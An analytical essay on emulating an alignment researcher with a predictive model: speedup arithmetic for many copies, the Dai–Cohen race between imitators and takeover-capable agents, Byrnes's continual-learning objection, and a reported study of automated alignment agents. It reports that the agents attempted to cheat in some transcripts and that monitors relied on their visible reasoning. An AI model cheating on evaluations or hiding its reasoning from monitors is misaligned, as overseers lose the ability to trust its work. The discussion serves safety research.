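A finished system's test score doesn't show whether its ability came from prediction alone or partly from rewards. If the pattern that Yue and colleagues found holds for the largest models, the base models already sometimes produce better answers than experts do, and prediction alone has taken them past the human level. If the curriculum result is a better guide, the rewards supplied some of the ability. To tell which is right, a developer would have to give the base model and the finished system the same hard problems, allow each thousands of attempts per problem, and check the answers automatically. Even a base model's success would be hard to interpret if its training text included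 solutions written by reward-trained systems.

Likewise, a system that cheats on a task may have learned that cheating is rewarded, or it may be copying the many people who have written about cheating. Cohen and Hutter's safety claim covers only supervised imitators of humans, so a reward-trained agent that escapes its restrictions doesn't refute it, nor does a chatbot that behaves well for years support it. The base model in the insecure-code experiment is closer to a test case, because it had only learned to match data. But it learned its bad behaviour from machine-written examples, not from a person chosen as worth copying.

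The team can make the comparison on a small scale if it keeps an untouched copy of its base policy. After each round of further training, it can give both versions the same proposals, many times each, and count how often each verdict appears. Where the two versions disagree, it can ask the researcher which verdict she would sign. This takes far less of her time than reviewing everything, and it catches changes in the model's verdicts that an average penalty per token would hide.

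## Whether a safe emulation would be useful enough

A team that gives up further training to keep its emulation safe gets an advisor about as good at alignment research as the researcher it emulates. That could still be valuable, because the researcher has limited time and the team could run a thousand copies of the emulation.

### What many copies can speed up

If 1,000 copies each think ten times as fast as a person, they do 10,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year. But no single line of thought in that year can be longer than ten years, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Take a project that needs W researcher-years in total, and whose longest chain of dependent steps would take one person L years. With N copies at s times human speed, it needs at least

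max(W / (N × s), L / s)

calendar years. The table applies this to three invented projects.

| Project | Total work | Longest chain | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck a large stock of published proofs | 500 researcher-years | 1 month | 18 days |
| Develop and test a family of training methods | 2,000 researcher-years | 15 years | 1.5 years |
| Build a new theory of how minds form goals | 20,000 researcher-years | 60 years | 6 years |

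Extra copies would help only with the proofs. The other two projects would go faster only if each copy thought faster, and even that has limits, because test models would take just as long to train. If a project alternates a week of thought with a week of experiments, thinking ten times as fast cuts each cycle from 2 weeks to 1.1, so the project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Copies could also be more patient than people. Cohen planned to record his household only while its members were on duty, so he expected the copies to feel well rested whenever they worked. A copy that worked around the clock would work nearly five times as many hours as someone who works 1,800 hours a year. However, a faithful copy that can see it has been reviewing proofs for 16 hours should start to write like a tired person. The operators can replace it with a fresh copy, but the fresh copy has only the old one's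 notes to continue from.

Finally, the team can ask for many answers and keep the best. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 emulated reviews contain an important insight, and that a judge sorts 90% of reviews correctly. The judge passes 9 of the 10 good reviews along with 99 ordinary ones. A second judge with independent errors would leave about 8 good reviews and 10 ordinary ones, which the team could read in a couple of days. If both judges are emulations of the same researcher, the second removes far fewer ordinary reviews. The method also works only if the researcher would sometimes have had the insight herself.

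### Whether the group is still at human level

As in HCH, a group of copies can exceed human-level capability even if no single copy does. After six months, a thousand copies running at ten times human speed reach the "max human" limit, which is about five years of work by a very capable group.

A large group of copies also lacks a protection that human organisations have. A harmful plan in a company usually needs the help of several different people, any of whom might report it. If 5% of people would report a plan, the chance that none of 100 independently chosen people reports it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With 100 copies of one person in the same circumstances, the chance could be as high as 95%, because if the original wouldn't report it, neither would the copies. Copying many different researchers would restore much of this protection, but somebody would have to record and test them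 all.

A little evidence suggests that groups behave worse than their members. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. The finding concerns AI agents in general, so it is only weak evidence about copies of people.

Cohen guessed that seven billion copies of the emulation, roughly one to monitor each living person, would be enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Dai asked why so many copies with slightly inhuman values wouldn't be a catastrophe. Cohen answered that the operators would control everything the copies saw and could reward them almost for free, which he called "a dictator's dream". Dai replied that no past solution to the problem of controlling so many people had been very robust, and that this much power might corrupt the real humans who held it.

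A thousand advisors that only write reports need much less control. If each runs at ten times human speed and writes one page per working day of its own time, the group produces 2.5 million pages a year, which 50 people could read at 200 pages a day. Understanding the reports well enough to catch a subtle error would take many more people.

### Whether the dangerous kind arrives first

In the same 2019 discussion, Dai argued that careful developers would probably lose a race to build a useful emulation. He expected developers to reach human-level AI with a crude training process and a lot of computing power. An AI that pursues goals needs little data about people at that stage, because it can learn about them once it is clever, but an imitator's developers have to use the crude process to model people directly. They need expensive special recordings, and they use computing power on irrelevant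 details, such as how an image triggers somebody's memories.

Dai also thought that an imitator must represent human values accurately to be safe, whereas a dangerous agent needs to know little more than that people have different values from its own and would oppose its plans. He pointed out that reward-trained agents had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had.

Cohen thought the games were a special case because agents in them can assume that the other players play more or less as they do, which gives them a model of their opponents. An agent trying to take over the world couldn't rely on that assumption. It would have to predict how people reason about strategy, what makes them suspicious, and how they would respond to plans it might never carry out. Cohen also expected operators to keep a slightly inaccurate imitator under control by giving it strong incentives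 to do ordinary tasks.

His estimate of the race went roughly like this. Let h be the number of training steps needed to predict people well, and h + d the number after which a goal-seeking agent could take over the world. If the careful team has f times as much computing power as the reckless one, the reckless team takes

f × (h + d) / h

times as long to reach its goal. With f = 2 and d equal to a tenth of h, this is 2.2. A careful team that needed ten months to build its imitator would then have another year to use it.

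If Dai is right, though, the dangerous agent needs fewer than h steps. If it needs 0.4 × h, the reckless team finishes in eight months, two months before the imitator is ready. In this simple model, the careful team comes first only if the dangerous agent needs more than 1/f of the training that a good imitator needs. Neither Dai nor Cohen had a way to measure what fraction of that training the agent would need. Dai added that the reckless team could sell early agents for jobs that require little understanding of people and spend the income on more computers. Cohen called this a good point.

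Later developments fit neither account very well. Developers found that they could train predictors on text people had already written, without recording any households, so imitation in general was neither as expensive nor as late to arrive as Dai expected. They then used the same predictors as the starting point for reward training. Accurately emulating one particular expert is still hard, as the weak results for digital twins suggest. Developers today must decide what to do with a predictive model they already have, rather than which of two systems to build.

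Dai was sceptical of Cohen's plan, as he was of every other plan for safe AI, but he thought it might be worth including among several.

### Whether a frozen copy can learn

The ten-year example assumes that a copy can keep learning for that long. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an imitator could keep learning for even a few months. He raised this objection in 2025 in reply to a proposal by Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents.

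Wyeth's scheme starts with a careful human who takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under strict rules. Developers train a model to imitate the two working together, and that model then takes advice from an even smarter AI. The scheme relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe.

A bet shows how the rules might work. The human can take $6, or she can draw one of ten coded numbers at random and win $10 if a certain digit of the decoded number is a 1. Only the advisor can decode the numbers. If it proves that seven of them win, the gamble is worth at least $7 on average and she should take it. If it proves that only five win, it may be hiding that the other five lose, which would make the gamble worth only $5. But if she knows that the other five are too hard even for the advisor to decode, it can't have picked which results to hide. Half of them should win, so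 the gamble is worth $7.50.

The human therefore needs to know what the advisor cannot compute. Wyeth later doubted that his scheme would work in practice, partly because a language model can do an enormous amount of calculation during pretraining, which makes its limits hard to know. He still thought the scheme could help with theory.

Byrnes objected to the imitation step because he thought it would lose the human's most important ability, which is to keep learning as she works. He accepted that an imitator can capture what a person knows at a given moment. But a person who spends months on a hard problem changes her brain as she goes, while the parameters of a finished imitator stay fixed.

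He proposed a test involving AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. Developers would stop its training at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and train an ordinary neural network on a record of every stage of its improvement. They would then freeze the network and have it continue the process. Byrnes felt very strongly that it couldn't reach 3500, a rating far beyond any human's. Wyeth agreed about today's methods but thought a future imitator might manage it if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero would have.

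Developers could instead let the imitator keep changing its parameters while it works. Byrnes replied that this might restore the ability but would undermine the safety argument, because something other than imitation would then shape the system. He gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are always nice to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being nice to them.

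Wyeth said he wanted a system that learns during use because it is imitating a human, and humans learn. He did not want to freeze the system or give it a new goal. Its training would still reward only matching the human, but over much longer periods. Byrnes then asked why developers would need the rest of the scheme if they could find a learning algorithm that matched an adult called Joe. He said they could run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times human speed and ask them to solve the problem.

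Wyeth doubted that anyone could faithfully imitate a person for a thousand years, and said it wasn't clear what the right behaviour would be, since nobody has lived that long. He thought running a fleet of copies in parallel for shorter periods would be powerful, but presumed it would still be much less capable than easier and riskier options. He also wanted a plan that could eventually go beyond human ability.

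Byrnes (2026) developed the argument further in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A language model may be able to imitate someone before or after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, because it has read plenty of text by people at both stages. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of learning in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has invented yet. He imagines a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, with linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Each sentence in the textbooks connects one unfamiliar concept to another. The model gets a fixed number of processing steps for each word it writes, and he predicts that this isn't enough to understand the textbooks and build on them.

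Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the model can write notes to itself, so it doesn't have to understand everything in a single pass. A good note could put a difficult idea in a form that the model grasps quickly on the next reading. Byrnes replied that such notes are just another textbook to a model that still doesn't know the subject. The same reader thought that reward training might teach a model to write notes that suit it unusually well, and that much AI research needs only concepts the model already has. If so, the notes might be good enough, but the reward training would raise the safety problem again.

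Levine and colleagues got very simple Python from models trained on pre-1931 text, which is roughly what Byrnes would expect. But those models were small and saw only a few examples of the language, which help much less than a textbook would. A better test would use a very large model whose training text leaves out a whole modern field.

How much the objection matters depends on the job. The snapshot may be enough to review a training method built from familiar ideas, but the new theory in the table would need sixty years of work in which later ideas build on earlier ones. If a frozen copy can usefully build on its own notes for only a month, 1,000 copies would still do 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year, but in 120,000 separate one-month pieces.

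### What automated researchers can already do

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported what current AI systems can contribute to alignment research. They used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

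The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On each test, it was

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. This mean falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method also failed if it clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

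The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and the improvement held up on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the automated methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. At least one human idea was strong, though, since Anthropic puts the best automated method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

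The contest was also uneven because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts per problem. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. The agents' advantage may owe as much to repeated attempts as to better ideas, and emulated researchers could make repeated attempts too. In another experiment, however, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems like these, emulating the researchers to get their initial ideas would probably add little.

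The agents are not pure imitators, because Claude's developers trained it with rewards as well as on human text. A team that insists on pure imitation therefore can't use them, even though they cost about $4 an hour and Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Someone would have to put a purely predictive model of the same size through the same procedure to find out how much ability the team would lose.

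Another experiment suggests that an advisor can be less capable than the system it helps to align. Anthropic asked the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This is encouraging for human-level advisors, but Sonnet could see from the tests whether it was succeeding.

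There is no such test for the team's own question, which is whether a method would keep a powerful AI honest in situations nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because public tests exist for them, and they cite an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous where fallible human judgement decides whether the work is good. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, dealt with a harder subject, how people can oversee models smarter than themselves. Its agents could also measure their progress, by how well a strong model learned from a weaker one.

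Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for any test to exist, and that its tests only approximate real misbehaviour. It did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reward training on other tasks. The agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or roughly four times per problem. The monitor could catch these attempts partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, which future models may not do. A faithful copy of an honest researcher would have less reason to cheat, which is the main benefit the team would get in return for the lost ability.

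### How much help would be enough

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people only need to build AI agents that can safely take over from human safety researchers, and can leave the problem of aligning vastly superhuman AI to those agents. By this standard, an accurate and trustworthy emulation might be enough, since it is the kind of AI most like the researcher it replaces.

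Carlsmith's standard is higher, because his assistant must also do better research than humans. A faithful emulation could be trustworthy enough for him, but each copy would be no better than its original, so any improvement would have to come from speed and numbers. In his 2025 writing on automating the field, Carlsmith expects experimental work to be easier to hand over than conceptual work, because people can check the results more easily. The August study supports him on experiments. An emulated expert would be most useful for the conceptual work, where Byrnes's objection is strongest.

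The amount of help needed also depends on how much time there is. If finding the answer takes 15 years of reasoning, one step after another, the copies in the example need at least 18 months. Even trustworthy copies would be too late if another developer built a dangerous system within a year. Wyeth called running a faithful copy of a researcher at ten times human speed a very promising path, but worried that it would be too slow compared with what the smartest models could do.

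Few developers would voluntarily accept that disadvantage across all their products, for the competitive reasons that worried Christiano. Cohen's plan depended on convincing every serious AI developer that running a superhuman agent was unacceptably dangerous, which he considered neither trivial nor hopeless. Light reward training may not be a safe compromise, because Cohen and his coauthors' theorem about KL penalties shows that staying close to an imitator can give little protection.

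A narrower use, emulating an expert reviewer, would cost much less. A developer who already had a predictive model would mainly need recordings of the expert, careful prompts and a lot of testing. Reward-trained agents could still do the work that tests can score, and the emulation could review proposals that no test covers. Even a slow and expensive emulation would cost far less than the researcher's own time.

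If the emulated researcher rejected a method that everyone else wanted to use, following her advice might delay a product by months. Under that pressure, the developer might ignore her review.
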